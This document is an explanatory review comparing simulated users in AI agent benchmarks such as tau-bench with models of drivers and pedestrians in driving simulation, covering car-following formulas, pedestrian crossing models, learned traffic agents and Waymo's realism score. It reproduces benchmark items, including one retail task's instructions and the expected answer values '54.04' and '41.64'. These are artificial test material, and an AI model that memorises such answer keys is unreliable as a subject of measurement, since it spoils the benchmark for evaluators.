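# Simulated users and counterpart agents in AI evaluation, compared with models of drivers and pedestrians in driving simulation

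## What does a simulated person do in a driving test and in an agent test?

Automated vehicles share the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and customer-service AI agents talk with customers. Measuring how reliably either system works requires other people in the test, and most tests use models in their place. A simulated road user is a model that moves another driver, cyclist or pedestrian in a driving simulation. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person an AI agent is working for. An "agent" here is a language model that can operate software tools as well as write messages. Some tests also include a counterpart agent, a simulated party with its own aims, such as a negotiator, a colleague or a customer to whom the agent is trying to sell something. The driving system or AI agent being measured is called the system under test. Its measured crash rate or success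 rate depends partly on its own quality and partly on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

Testing with real people is slow and expensive, the same situation is hard to repeat, and on the road people can be hurt. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a driving testbed that rebuilds recorded street scenes in three dimensions, describes real-world testing as costly, potentially unsafe and difficult to scale. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (2022) notes that developers can rarely evaluate a vehicle directly in safety-critical scenarios on real roads. Testers cannot, for example, ask a pedestrian to step in front of a moving car. A conversation with a customer-service agent carries no such danger, and simulating the customer is useful mainly because it saves money and makes tests easier to repeat. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong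 and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of running all 279 of its customer-service tasks once at about $40, including the simulated user. A language model can also play the same customer again with no memory of the previous attempt, which a person cannot do.

Both kinds of simulation are older than the systems they now test. Traffic engineers built microsimulators, programs that move each vehicle separately according to a rule for following the car ahead. One such rule, the Intelligent Driver Model of 2000, still controls the traffic in several benchmarks. A model that treats pedestrians as bodies moved by "social forces" dates from 1995. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, trace the use of simulators for automated driving back to ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that learned to steer. Researchers on spoken dialogue systems, the automated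 telephone services of the 2000s, needed simulated callers to try their systems on. In 2007 Jost Schatzmann and colleagues evaluated an "agenda-based" simulator, which keeps the caller's goals in a stack and works from the top. By 2013 Olivier Pietquin and Helen Hastie had published a survey of ways to evaluate simulated callers. Language models later replaced the hand-written rules and produced fluent text. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, put the agenda stack back underneath a language model, because simulators without one tend to forget goals and give away information too early.

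### One driving rollout

A rollout is a single run of a driving simulation, and it usually starts from a recording of real traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The simulator loads the map, the traffic lights, and the position and speed of every nearby road user at one recorded moment. The planner, the part of the driving system that chooses a path, receives this scene and returns a trajectory. A controller turns the trajectory into a movement that a real car could make. The simulator then moves the other road users one step, and the planner receives the new scene. In the Waymo challenge, the recording supplies 1.1 seconds of history, and the simulation then runs for 8 seconds at ten steps a second with up to 128 road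 users.

The main design choice is how the other road users move. In log replay, they repeat their recorded actions whatever the system under test does. In a closed loop, each side's actions change what the other meets next. For example, if the human driver in the recording kept a steady speed but the planner slows down, the car behind will hit the test vehicle under log replay, whereas in a closed loop it will brake. The terms can mislead, because nuPlan has a mode called "closed-loop non-reactive" in which only the tested car moves freely and all the others replay the log. In nuPlan's reactive mode, the surrounding vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's speed from the gap to whatever is ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log in that mode, and Karnchanachari and colleagues found their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". Montali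 and colleagues apply a stricter standard for closed-loop simulation. They bar any entry that computes all eight seconds in advance, and require each simulated road user to take in the updated scene at every step.

At the end the simulator scores the drive. In nuPlan's closed-loop modes the score for one scenario is

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers $m_i$ cover the conditions that can reduce a drive's score to zero: causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, making no progress and driving against the traffic. The terms $s_j$ run from 0 to 1, and their weights $w_j$ are 5 for keeping enough time to collision (the seconds left before an impact if nobody changes course), 5 for progress along the route, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A planner with a progress score of 0.8 and perfect scores on everything else gets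 15/16, or about 0.94. If it also causes a crash that sets the collision multiplier to zero, it scores 0. Collisions that are not the planner's fault do not lower this multiplier, so the score depends heavily on who is at fault, which in turn depends on how the other cars behave.

To measure how much replayed traffic inflates crash counts, Li and colleagues ran four planners through the same scenes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that followed their recorded routes but braked for obstacles. A collision counted as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle ran into it from behind. Across 656 paired episodes, the number with a collision that was not the planner's fault fell from 195 under replay to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6 per cent followed hard braking by the test vehicle. The number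 with an at-fault collision rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance. The planners ranked in the same order in both conditions.

Some papers still defend log replay, for reasonable reasons. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive road users but tests with replay, on the ground that reactive traffic would make it hard to separate the quality of the tested system from that of the traffic model. *DriveE2E* (2025) also chooses replay, because it offers real trajectories and reproducible runs, while reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic. The concern about reactive models is sound, since Montali and colleagues observe that cars under the Intelligent Driver Model are too accommodating. But replay also confounds the results. Montali and colleagues observe that replayed road users never give way, which makes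 real drivers look far too aggressive, and in an experiment by Li and colleagues the replayed cars added nearly two hundred crashes of their own.

### One customer-service episode

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (for "tool-agent-user"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent receives a written policy on matters such as which orders a customer may cancel, and tools for reading and changing a database of invented customers and orders. The simulated user receives an instruction that sets out who it is and what it wants. The agent can't see this instruction and has to learn what the user wants from the conversation. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

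In one retail task, the simulated user is instructed to play Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from a delivered order. He wants to swap his keyboard for one with clicky switches, and his thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple's system. If no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting is available, he will take one with no backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go.

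The simulated Rossi opens by giving the order number and mentioning "a couple of exchanges". The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, asks for an email address to confirm his identity. The instruction contains no email address, so the simulated user improvises, saying it would rather not share one in a chat and offering a name and postcode instead. The agent looks the customer up and asks which items he wants to exchange. The simulated user mentions only the keyboard. The agent checks the order and then the stock list, finds that the preferred model is unavailable, and offers two others. The simulated user picks the one without a backlight, as instructed, and confirms. The agent submits the exchange, and the order's status changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

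The thermostat comes up only now. The agent finds the right model and gets a second confirmation, but the tool returns an error because the shop allows one exchange per order and this order no longer counts as delivered. Under the policy, the agent was supposed to collect every item before making the call. The agent hands the case to a human, which ends the episode. Most episodes end instead when the simulated user judges that it has finished and writes a stop marker.

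A program then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. Here the answer key has a single exchange covering both items, but the database shows an exchange of the keyboard alone, so the agent scores 0, with no partial credit. Some tasks also require certain facts in the agent's messages. In one, the customer asks how much money each of two options would save, and the program searches the messages for "54.04" and "41.64". This grading is quick and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass while breaking a rule, for instance by making a return without asking for confirmation. The answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults in their grading or wording. Yao and colleagues run each task several times because an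 agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt.

In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the simulated user plays a telephone company's customer and has its own tools for operating a mock phone. The phone's state helps determine whether the task succeeds. When the agent suggests turning off airplane mode or reseating the SIM card, the simulated user calls the matching tool, reads the status bar and reports what it shows.

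### The two tests side by side

The driving test begins with a real event, and the recording also shows what the real drivers did next. People wrote the instruction for Yusuf Rossi, a simulated user in τ-bench, and refined it over trial runs until it allowed only one correct outcome. There is no real conversation to compare with his. Chat logs do provide naturalistic data on conversations, meaning records of people acting in ordinary life rather than in a staged task, but τ-bench does not use them.

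Serious crashes are rare in ordinary driving, so test designers search their recordings for difficult scenes, whereas agents fail often enough for a few hundred episodes to be informative. In the first τ-bench results, GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of retail tasks and 35 per cent of airline tasks. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the March 2026 revision, text agents that reason before replying scored about 85 per cent, but the best model at the time completed only about 25 per cent of a new set of banking tasks that require searching through 698 documents. On *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed 98 per cent of telecom tasks and 82 per cent of retail tasks, while a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, completed 7 per cent of the retail tasks.

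| | Driving simulation | Tests of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who is simulated | Other drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | The user; sometimes a customer, negotiator or colleague with separate aims |
| What data exist | Large sets of recorded trajectories, such as nuPlan's 1,282 hours | Hand-written roles and invented databases; real chat logs exist but seldom underlie the tasks |
| What is scored | At-fault collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort | Final state of the database, facts given to the user |
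| How rare the failures are | Very rare on real roads; common in selected scenes (139 at-fault episodes in 656 for Li and colleagues) | Common: from about 2% to over 90% of tasks, depending on model and domain |

### Three standards for a simulated person

People can mean different things when they call a simulator "realistic" or "faithful". Behavioural realism is how closely simulated behaviour matches that of real people. Montali and colleagues define it as a match with the whole distribution of what people do on the road, including drivers who hesitate and drivers who push in. They point out that a low crash rate alone doesn't show realism, because simulated cars that never move also avoid collisions.

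Instruction fidelity is how well a simulated user follows the role that the test assigns it, whether or not real people act that way. Zheng and colleagues call this "behavioral fidelity", which is easily confused with realism. They score it separately from the agent's success because a simulator that breaks its role can help the agent, for example by revealing a constraint before being asked. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations for naturalness and for whether the simulator followed its guidelines and instructions. They found errors by the simulated user in 47 per cent of airline conversations, 40 per cent of retail ones and 16 per cent of those with the mock phone. Most errors were harmless, but 13 per cent of the airline conversations contained one that made the task impossible. Yao and colleagues had earlier attributed at most 4 per cent of 50 failed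 airline episodes to the simulated user. Their figure is a share of failures rather than of all conversations, but this difference does not explain the gap. The agent in the later study failed about 44 per cent of airline tasks, so if the annotated conversations were typical, errors by the simulated user could account for up to three in ten failures. The two studies used different language models as the user, which may explain part of the gap.

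Outcome validity is how closely results from simulated people match results from real people. Testing it directly requires real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated user with humans on 165 τ-bench tasks and kept the agent and the grading the same. Li and colleagues made no such comparison for their reactive traffic, and say that its match to real driving is untested.

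A simulator can do well on one of these standards and badly on another, as in the Rossi episode. The simulated user's instruction fidelity was good because every fact it gave agreed with its instruction, although a strict annotator might object that a customer who wants everything done in one go should have named the thermostat when the agent asked. But if most real customers with two items to exchange would name both in their first message, the simulated Rossi was unrealistic. In that case, an agent that knew about both items from the start might well have made one correct exchange and passed, and the test would have recorded a failure that real customers would seldom meet. A replayed car, by contrast, moves exactly as a real driver once did but still runs into a vehicle that the real driver would have seen slowing down.

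## How are simulated drivers and pedestrians built from recorded traffic?

Developers replace the recorded movements with a model of how people move, so that the simulated traffic reacts to the system under test. They use recordings to set the model's parameters. The models range from a formula with half a dozen parameters to neural networks trained on hundreds of thousands of street scenes.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

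Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to reproduce jams on German motorways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is positive when the follower is the faster of the two:

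$$\dot v = a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^4 - (s^*/s)^2\bigr), \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, $T$ is the time gap the driver prefers to keep, $s_0$ is the distance left in stopped traffic, $a$ is the maximum acceleration, and $b$ is the braking the driver finds comfortable. The desired gap $s^*$ grows when the car is closing in on the car ahead. The speed term reduces the acceleration as the car nears $v_0$, and the gap term makes the car brake when the actual gap $s$ falls short of $s^*$.

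Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data*, fitted IDM to naturalistic data from Shanghai. Their values, rounded, are $v_0$ = 32.8 m/s, $T$ = 1.31 s, $s_0$ = 1.30 m, $a$ = 0.94 m/s² and $b$ = 0.89 m/s². Take a car doing 15 m/s (54 km/h), 25 metres behind a leader doing 13 m/s:

$$s^* = 1.3 + 15 \times 1.31 + \frac{15 \times 2}{2\sqrt{0.94 \times 0.89}} \approx 1.3 + 19.7 + 16.4 = 37.4\ \text{m}$$

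$$\dot v = 0.94\left[1-\left(\frac{15}{32.8}\right)^4-\left(\frac{37.4}{25}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.94\,(1 - 0.04 - 2.24) \approx -1.2\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The follower brakes moderately. If the leader were also travelling at 15 m/s, the desired gap would shrink to 21 metres and the follower would speed up slightly, at about 0.24 m/s².

In *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, Kesting and Treiber (2008) fit IDM's parameters to three recordings, each four to seven minutes long, from a radar-equipped car in Stuttgart's afternoon traffic. The leading car repeated its recorded path, while IDM controlled a simulated follower that started at the recorded gap and speed. A genetic algorithm (a search that mutates and recombines the best candidates) looked for the parameters that kept the simulated gap closest to the recorded one. Kesting and Treiber compared gaps rather than speeds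 because small speed errors can add up to a large error in distance.

The best fits still missed the recorded gap by 11 to 29 per cent. For two of the recordings, the fitted desired speed was about 250 km/h, the highest value the search allowed. Those drivers were stuck behind other cars throughout, so the data held no information about their desired speed. Kesting and Treiber also tried adding a reaction time, which made almost no difference, and they infer that drivers make up for their delay by anticipating. Much of the remaining error seemed to come from individual drivers changing their behaviour over time, which a fixed set of parameters cannot reproduce.

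Variation between recordings matters more than the exact formula. When Xu and colleagues gave each Shanghai trajectory its own parameters, IDM's typical gap error was 1.55 metres, compared with 9.04 metres when all trajectories shared one set. A new formula, found with the help of a language-model agent, reduced these errors only to 1.41 and 8.99 metres. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) warns against using the individual parameters to classify drivers as cautious or pushy, because the fitted values reflect the surrounding traffic as well as the driver.

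IDM describes driving in a single lane and contains no steering, so simulators that need lane changes add a separate rule. This is usually MOBIL, which compares the accelerations that IDM would give the affected drivers before and after a move. IDM also leaves out negotiation. Two drivers approaching a merge watch each other, and one speeds up or lets the other in, but an IDM car responds only to the vehicle directly ahead in its lane. Suppose the vehicle under test cuts in 8 metres ahead of the Shanghai car, with both moving at 15 m/s. The Shanghai car does nothing while its neighbour edges over, then brakes at about 5.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop, even though the gap is not shrinking. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists exaggerated braking during lane changes among the model's known faults, along with its omission of randomness,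 misjudged distances and attention to more than one car ahead.

IDM is also collision-free by design, as long as the car can physically brake hard enough. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this makes it, like any car-following model that cannot crash, unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. An IDM driver is never distracted and always responds at once, so a planner can habitually cut in too close in IDM traffic without causing a collision.

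### Walking, and deciding when to cross

The social-force model treats a walker's acceleration as a sum of pushes and pulls:

$$\frac{d\mathbf v}{dt} = \frac{v_d\,\mathbf e - \mathbf v}{\tau} + \sum_i \mathbf f_i$$

The first term pulls the walker towards a destination, in direction $\mathbf e$, at a preferred speed $v_d$, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the walker returns to that speed after a disturbance. The forces $\mathbf f_i$ push the walker away from other people, walls and kerbs. This produces plausible movement through a crowd, but it poorly describes someone standing at the kerb and judging an approaching car. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2023) uses social forces only to move the pedestrian across the road, and models the decision to step out separately.

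Their decision model is one of gap acceptance: it gives the probability that a pedestrian will take a particular gap between two cars. The main input is looming, the rate at which the approaching car's image widens in the pedestrian's eye. For a car of width $w$ at distance $Z$ and speed $v$,

$$\dot\theta = \frac{wv}{Z^2 + w^2/4}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-V}}, \qquad V = -2.14\,\ln\dot\theta - 9.95$$

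where $p$ is the probability of crossing and the model takes $\dot\theta$ at the moment the previous car has just passed. Consider a car 1.95 metres wide, approaching at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and four seconds away. It is 53.6 metres off, so $\dot\theta$ is about 0.0091 radians a second, $V$ is 0.11, and the pedestrian crosses with probability 0.53. With a three-second gap the probability drops to about 0.25.

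For the same four-second gap, the formula gives a higher probability of crossing when the car is faster: 0.61 at 35 mph, compared with 0.43 at 25 mph. This is because the faster car is further away and its image grows more slowly. People in the experiments behaved this way too. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) argues that this behaviour, though it looks like a dangerous mistake, is rational for somebody whose eyesight is noisy, since a simulated pedestrian that makes the best of imprecise vision shows the same pattern.

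The coefficients come from 4,270 trials in which 60 people faced 12 combinations of speed and gap in a virtual-reality room with a projected street. In another experiment with a stream of cars, 27.9 per cent accepted the first three-second gap, 10.5 per cent the next one and 8.1 per cent the one after that. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to people's reluctance to take a gap that is no better than one they have already turned down. Adding this rule improved the model's fit. But the bolder participants may have crossed already, and these explanations can't be distinguished using a model that pools everyone's choices.

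Street data give further reason to doubt that one set of coefficients applies everywhere. *Wait or cross?* (2026) tabulates field studies with opposite results on waiting time. In Kanpur, India, where cameras recorded 2,401 gaps at unmarked intersections, pedestrians who had waited longer were less likely to accept a gap. In Babol, Iran, they were more likely to accept one. *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) reports that almost 82 per cent of the pedestrians it observed used "rolling gaps", crossing lane by lane as each one cleared. Pedestrians on the virtual street could not do this because it had only one lane.

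A gap-acceptance formula gives the chance of crossing but not the moment of stepping out, which matters a good deal to an oncoming vehicle. At 30 mph, one second of hesitation is 13 metres of road. Evidence-accumulation models, borrowed from laboratory psychology, supply the timing. The simulated person keeps a running tally $D$ of evidence that it is safe to go:

$$dD = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The drift $\mu$ is the strength of the evidence at that moment, which usually depends on how far away the car is in time and distance, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. The pedestrian moves when $D$ reaches a boundary. With a boundary of 1 and a constant drift of 0.5 per second, the pedestrian waits two seconds on average, and halving the drift doubles the average wait. If the car slows down, the drift rises and the pedestrian sets off sooner.

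*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic, 23 of them co-authored by at least one of the reviewers. Several comparisons found that accumulation accounts for the timing of people's responses better than a fixed delay or a fixed threshold. But when researchers reused an accumulation model on crossings in front of yielding vehicles without refitting it, it matched the data in fewer conditions than a choice model with a simple perceptual threshold. Most of the 28 publications did not test their models beyond the data used to fit them. Most of those that estimated parameters pooled the participants, so their models describe an average pedestrian more than the differences between pedestrians.

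### Learning to imitate recorded traffic

Since the early 2020s, developers have increasingly trained neural networks to control all the behavior of simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, including steering. The networks learn by imitation, typically from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has more than 480,000 nine-second scenes sampled ten times a second. A network receives the map, the traffic lights and the recent path of everyone in the scene, and predicts what each road user will do next. Training adjusts it to give a higher probability to what the real person did. It learns behaviors such as merging from these examples, without hand-written rules.

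Many current systems work like a language model. They divide movement into short steps and keep a fixed vocabulary of "motion tokens", each standing for one small movement, such as going straight ahead or drifting slightly left while slowing. For a scene $C_t$ and a map $M$, the probability of a whole run is a product of single steps:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_{t+1}\mid C_t, M)$$

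At each step, the network $\pi$ gives every token a probability. The simulator then draws a token for each road user, moves them all accordingly, and feeds the new scene back into the network. Because the draws are random, a car can wait in one run and pull out in another, even if both runs start from the same scene.

Diffusion models instead produce a whole stretch of movement together. During training, a program takes a recorded set of trajectories $x$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

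$$z = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

The paths are almost intact at $\alpha$ = 0.99 and almost pure noise at $\alpha$ = 0.01. The network learns to recover the clean paths at every level in between. To generate traffic, it starts from pure noise and removes it, usually over many passes, until the paths fit the map and each other. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives each road user and each moment its own noise level, which lets it produce a scene in one pass or a few. It works on accelerations and turning rates, which a motion model converts into positions. In closed-loop simulation, the simulator runs only a short piece of the predicted future before a new one is generated, so that the traffic can respond to the system under test. Huang and colleagues argue that token models have trouble steering a particular car towards a distant goal and that ordinary diffusion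 is slow.

### How small errors grow

A network can predict the next tenth of a second very well and still drive badly for eight seconds, because each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a simulated car ends every step one centimetre too far to the left. After 80 steps it is 80 centimetres off. Now suppose that being off course also makes its driving worse, so that each step adds 3 per cent to the existing offset:

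$$e_{t+1} = 1.03\,e_t + 1\ \text{cm} \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_{80} = \frac{1.03^{80}-1}{0.03}\ \text{cm} \approx 3.2\ \text{m}$$

That is most of a lane's width. The numbers are only an illustration, but the mechanism is real. People rarely drift half out of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and the network performs worst when it has drifted far and has to recover.

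Wang, Zhao and Yi (2023) used several fixes to limit this drift in *Multiverse Transformer*, the winning entry in Waymo's 2023 simulation challenge. Their network predicted one second ahead but used only the first tenth of that prediction, and it took in a longer history as the simulation went on. Choosing at random among likely paths made the traffic more varied but also more prone to drift, so they did it only at intervals.

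Newer systems train on the model's own mistakes. CAT-K, a closed-loop fine-tuning method, starts with a network already trained to imitate recorded driving and runs it in simulation. At each step, the program takes the network's most likely motion tokens and picks the one that ends closest to the recorded path. The car therefore drifts into positions the network would plausibly reach by itself, without straying too far from the recorded path, and the network learns which movement leads back. Other methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards expert-like driving or penalizes crashes and broken rules.

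Fine-tuning modestly reduces collisions. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a collision rate of 5.5 per cent for SMART, a token model, and 4.7 per cent for CAT-K, its fine-tuned version. The rate of driving off the road stayed at 12.5 per cent. These rates are for eight-second runs and are still far above those on real streets.

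Some of the errors come from gaps in the recordings. A car's sensors capture only part of the street, so a log may show another driver braking but not the obstacle that caused it. A network that learns from such scenes may stop for no visible reason. Further training to follow the recorded path cannot fix this, because that path includes the unexplained stop. Wang, Xiang and colleagues therefore leave the simulator unchanged and train a second network to tell good behaviour from bad. They run the simulator many times from the same starting scenes, automatically label collisions, traffic violations and impossible movements, and train the second network on the results. During a simulation, this network scores the candidate movements and makes the better ones more likely to be chosen. Collisions fell by 31 per cent and traffic violations by 33 per cent.

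Reducing collisions can also make simulated behaviour less realistic. When the same team used its labelling rules directly to choose CAT-K's movements, collisions fell from 4.7 to 4.2 per cent, but the average distance between the recorded paths and the closest simulated ones rose from 1.99 to 2.37 metres. Fine-tuning is also limited because the practice runs start from scenes of people driving normally. A planner under test may stop in odd places or creep through a junction, and the simulated drivers around it then face a situation that neither the recordings nor the practice runs contained.

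### Typical traffic, dangerous traffic and a driver to judge against

How good a driver model is depends on what a tester wants from it. To estimate how often a vehicle will crash in ordinary service, the tester needs typical traffic, with lapses as frequent as they are in life. Fitting a model to average behaviour does not guarantee this. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and its normal spread, and then counted how often the real acceleration fell far outside. Many simulators assume a bell curve, under which a deviation of more than five standard deviations turns up about once in 1.7 million predictions. Chen and colleagues fitted a different curve,

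$$P(|\text{deviation}| > x) = \left(1+\frac{x}{c}\right)^{1/k}$$

and for speeding up and slowing down at one German motorway site they found $c$ = 2.21 and $k$ = −0.223. At $x$ = 5 this gives about one in 200. Across all their data, the bell curve underestimated such extremes by a factor of about 71,000 on average. Some of these surprises may be failures of the predicting network and not odd driving. But a simulator with the new curve also produced crash rates in line with real statistics, without the after-the-fact scaling that an earlier simulator had needed.

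To find out what makes a vehicle fail, testers can search recordings for difficult scenes or create dangerous traffic themselves. A learned model can generate this traffic if the tester changes how the model picks movements. SaFeR, a system by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, resamples the motion tokens to create critical situations while keeping movements feasible. With a diffusion model, the tester can bend one car's path towards the tested vehicle, add a little noise and let the network smooth the result into a path a driver might take. The behaviour must stay plausible, because testers learn nothing about a vehicle's planner when another car swerves into the vehicle at the last instant. To estimate the crash rate on the road from these scenes, the tester must weight each one by how often it occurs in real traffic.

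A reference driver takes the tested vehicle's place in the same conflict to show whether it would have crashed. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, describes a "competent and careful" human driver for this purpose. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². If it is closing on the other car at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before it brakes, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres more before the speeds match. So if the gap is at least 21 metres when the other car visibly starts to move over, the collision counts as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it too.

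Waymo, which operates robotaxis, built its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). Its reaction time depends on how quickly the scene departs from what a driver would have expected, so it responds faster to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that slows gradually. Bontje and colleagues review the research behind this idea, by Engström and colleagues (2024), which found that response times in real conflicts were longer when surprising evidence took longer to build up. However, Engström and colleagues fitted their model of how this evidence accumulates only to response times generated by a simpler regression, not directly to the drivers' response times.

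A reference driver such as NIEON is deliberately better than a typical driver, so it makes poor background traffic. A road full of NIEON drivers would have no distracted or drunk drivers. The average motorist is too low a standard for judging a vehicle, because the vehicle could pass while making an inattentive person's mistakes.

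## How closely do simulated road users match real ones?

Most developers of simulated traffic measure how closely it matches real traffic with one number, the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Waymo ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 and held none in 2026, though the leaderboards remain active, according to its *Challenges* page. Teams simulate the continuation of about 44,500 test scenes, and a program compares their traffic with recordings of what really happened, which the teams have not seen.

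### How the score works

Waymo has only one recording of each scene, so comparing a simulation directly with the recording would be unfair. A driver who waited at a junction might just as reasonably have gone, so a simulated driver who goes isn't necessarily wrong. The organisers therefore ask for 32 different eight-second continuations of each scene, treat them as samples from the simulator's distribution of possible futures, and compute how probable the recorded future is under that distribution.

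The program does this separately for each of the ten features listed on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision. The remaining three relate the road user to the map: leaving the road, distance to the road's edge and running a red light.

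For each road user and feature, the program pools the values from all 32 runs and all 80 time steps, and sorts these 2,560 values into bins. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, describe a version with 20 bins. If $\hat P(k)$ is the share of simulated values in bin $k$, and the recorded value at time $t$ falls in bin $k_t$, the feature's score is a geometric mean over the $T$ recorded steps:

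$$m = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\hat P(k_t)\right)^{1/T}$$

An empty bin would make the whole product zero, so the program first adds 0.1 to the count in every bin.

A toy case with three speed bins and four time steps shows how this behaves. Suppose the recorded car pulls away from a junction, spending two steps at 5–10 m/s and then two at 10–15 m/s. The 32 simulated runs supply 128 speeds: 16 below 5 m/s, 64 in the middle bin and 48 in the top one. The shares are 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375, so

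$$m = (0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.375 \times 0.375)^{1/4} \approx 0.43$$

If all the simulated cars stayed in the middle bin, the score would be about 0.03, because the top bin would contain only the added 0.1. Varied traffic therefore scores well. When Montali and colleagues drew 32 varied runs from a motion-prediction network, the runs scored 11 per cent higher than one run repeated 32 times.

In the toy case, 32 copies of the recording would score 0.5 rather than 1, because the copied speeds also split evenly between two bins. No simulator could score higher in that case, so the score of the real logs serves as a practical ceiling. A simulated car that started fast and then slowed down would also score 0.5, although the real car did the opposite. Montali and colleagues chose to ignore timing so that the score would not drop when a simulated driver did the same things as the real driver at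 slightly different moments.

The total is a weighted average of the features, which the program then averages over all scenes. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives feature scores for SMART-R1, a version of the SMART token model trained further with reinforcement learning:

| Feature | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.387 |
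| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.408 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.522 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.661 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.10 | 0.392 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.971 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.682 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.955 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.982 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **0.786** |

The measures for collisions and leaving the road account for 0.48 of the overall score of 0.786, so a simulator can score well even if its speeds and distances match the recording only loosely.

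### Current scores

In Waymo's 2023 contest, the best entry scored 0.645 and the real logs scored 0.722. Simulated cars that kept their last speed and heading scored 0.287. Waymo has since changed the features and how it computes them, so scores from different years are not comparable. Under the 2025 rules, Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for their own system and 0.7861 for the next best, TrajTok. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a score of 0.8330 for the real logs, taken from a 2024 paper. That paper came out before Waymo added the red-light feature, so its figure is only roughly comparable with the 2025 scores.

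Random driving, at the bottom of the scale, still scores well above zero. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* reports 0.454 for random driving and 0.820 for real logs, at the top of the scale, on scenes with no recorded collisions or road departures.

Learned models score higher than hand-written rules. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) tested SUMO, a long-established traffic simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, under the 2024 rules. SUMO scored 0.653, compared with 0.751 for a SMART model. The differences among the leading models have become tiny, though. Ahmadi and colleagues lead by 0.0006, and the standard error of their score on validation data is about 0.0003. They suggest that scores may have levelled off partly because the metric is inadequate, and not because the simulators have reached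 their limit.

A higher score doesn't guarantee better driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a fine-tuned SMART model with simulated drivers that learned by practising against copies of themselves, with some human data to keep them from developing odd habits. The SMART model scored higher (0.755 against 0.725) but collided more and completed fewer of its tasks.

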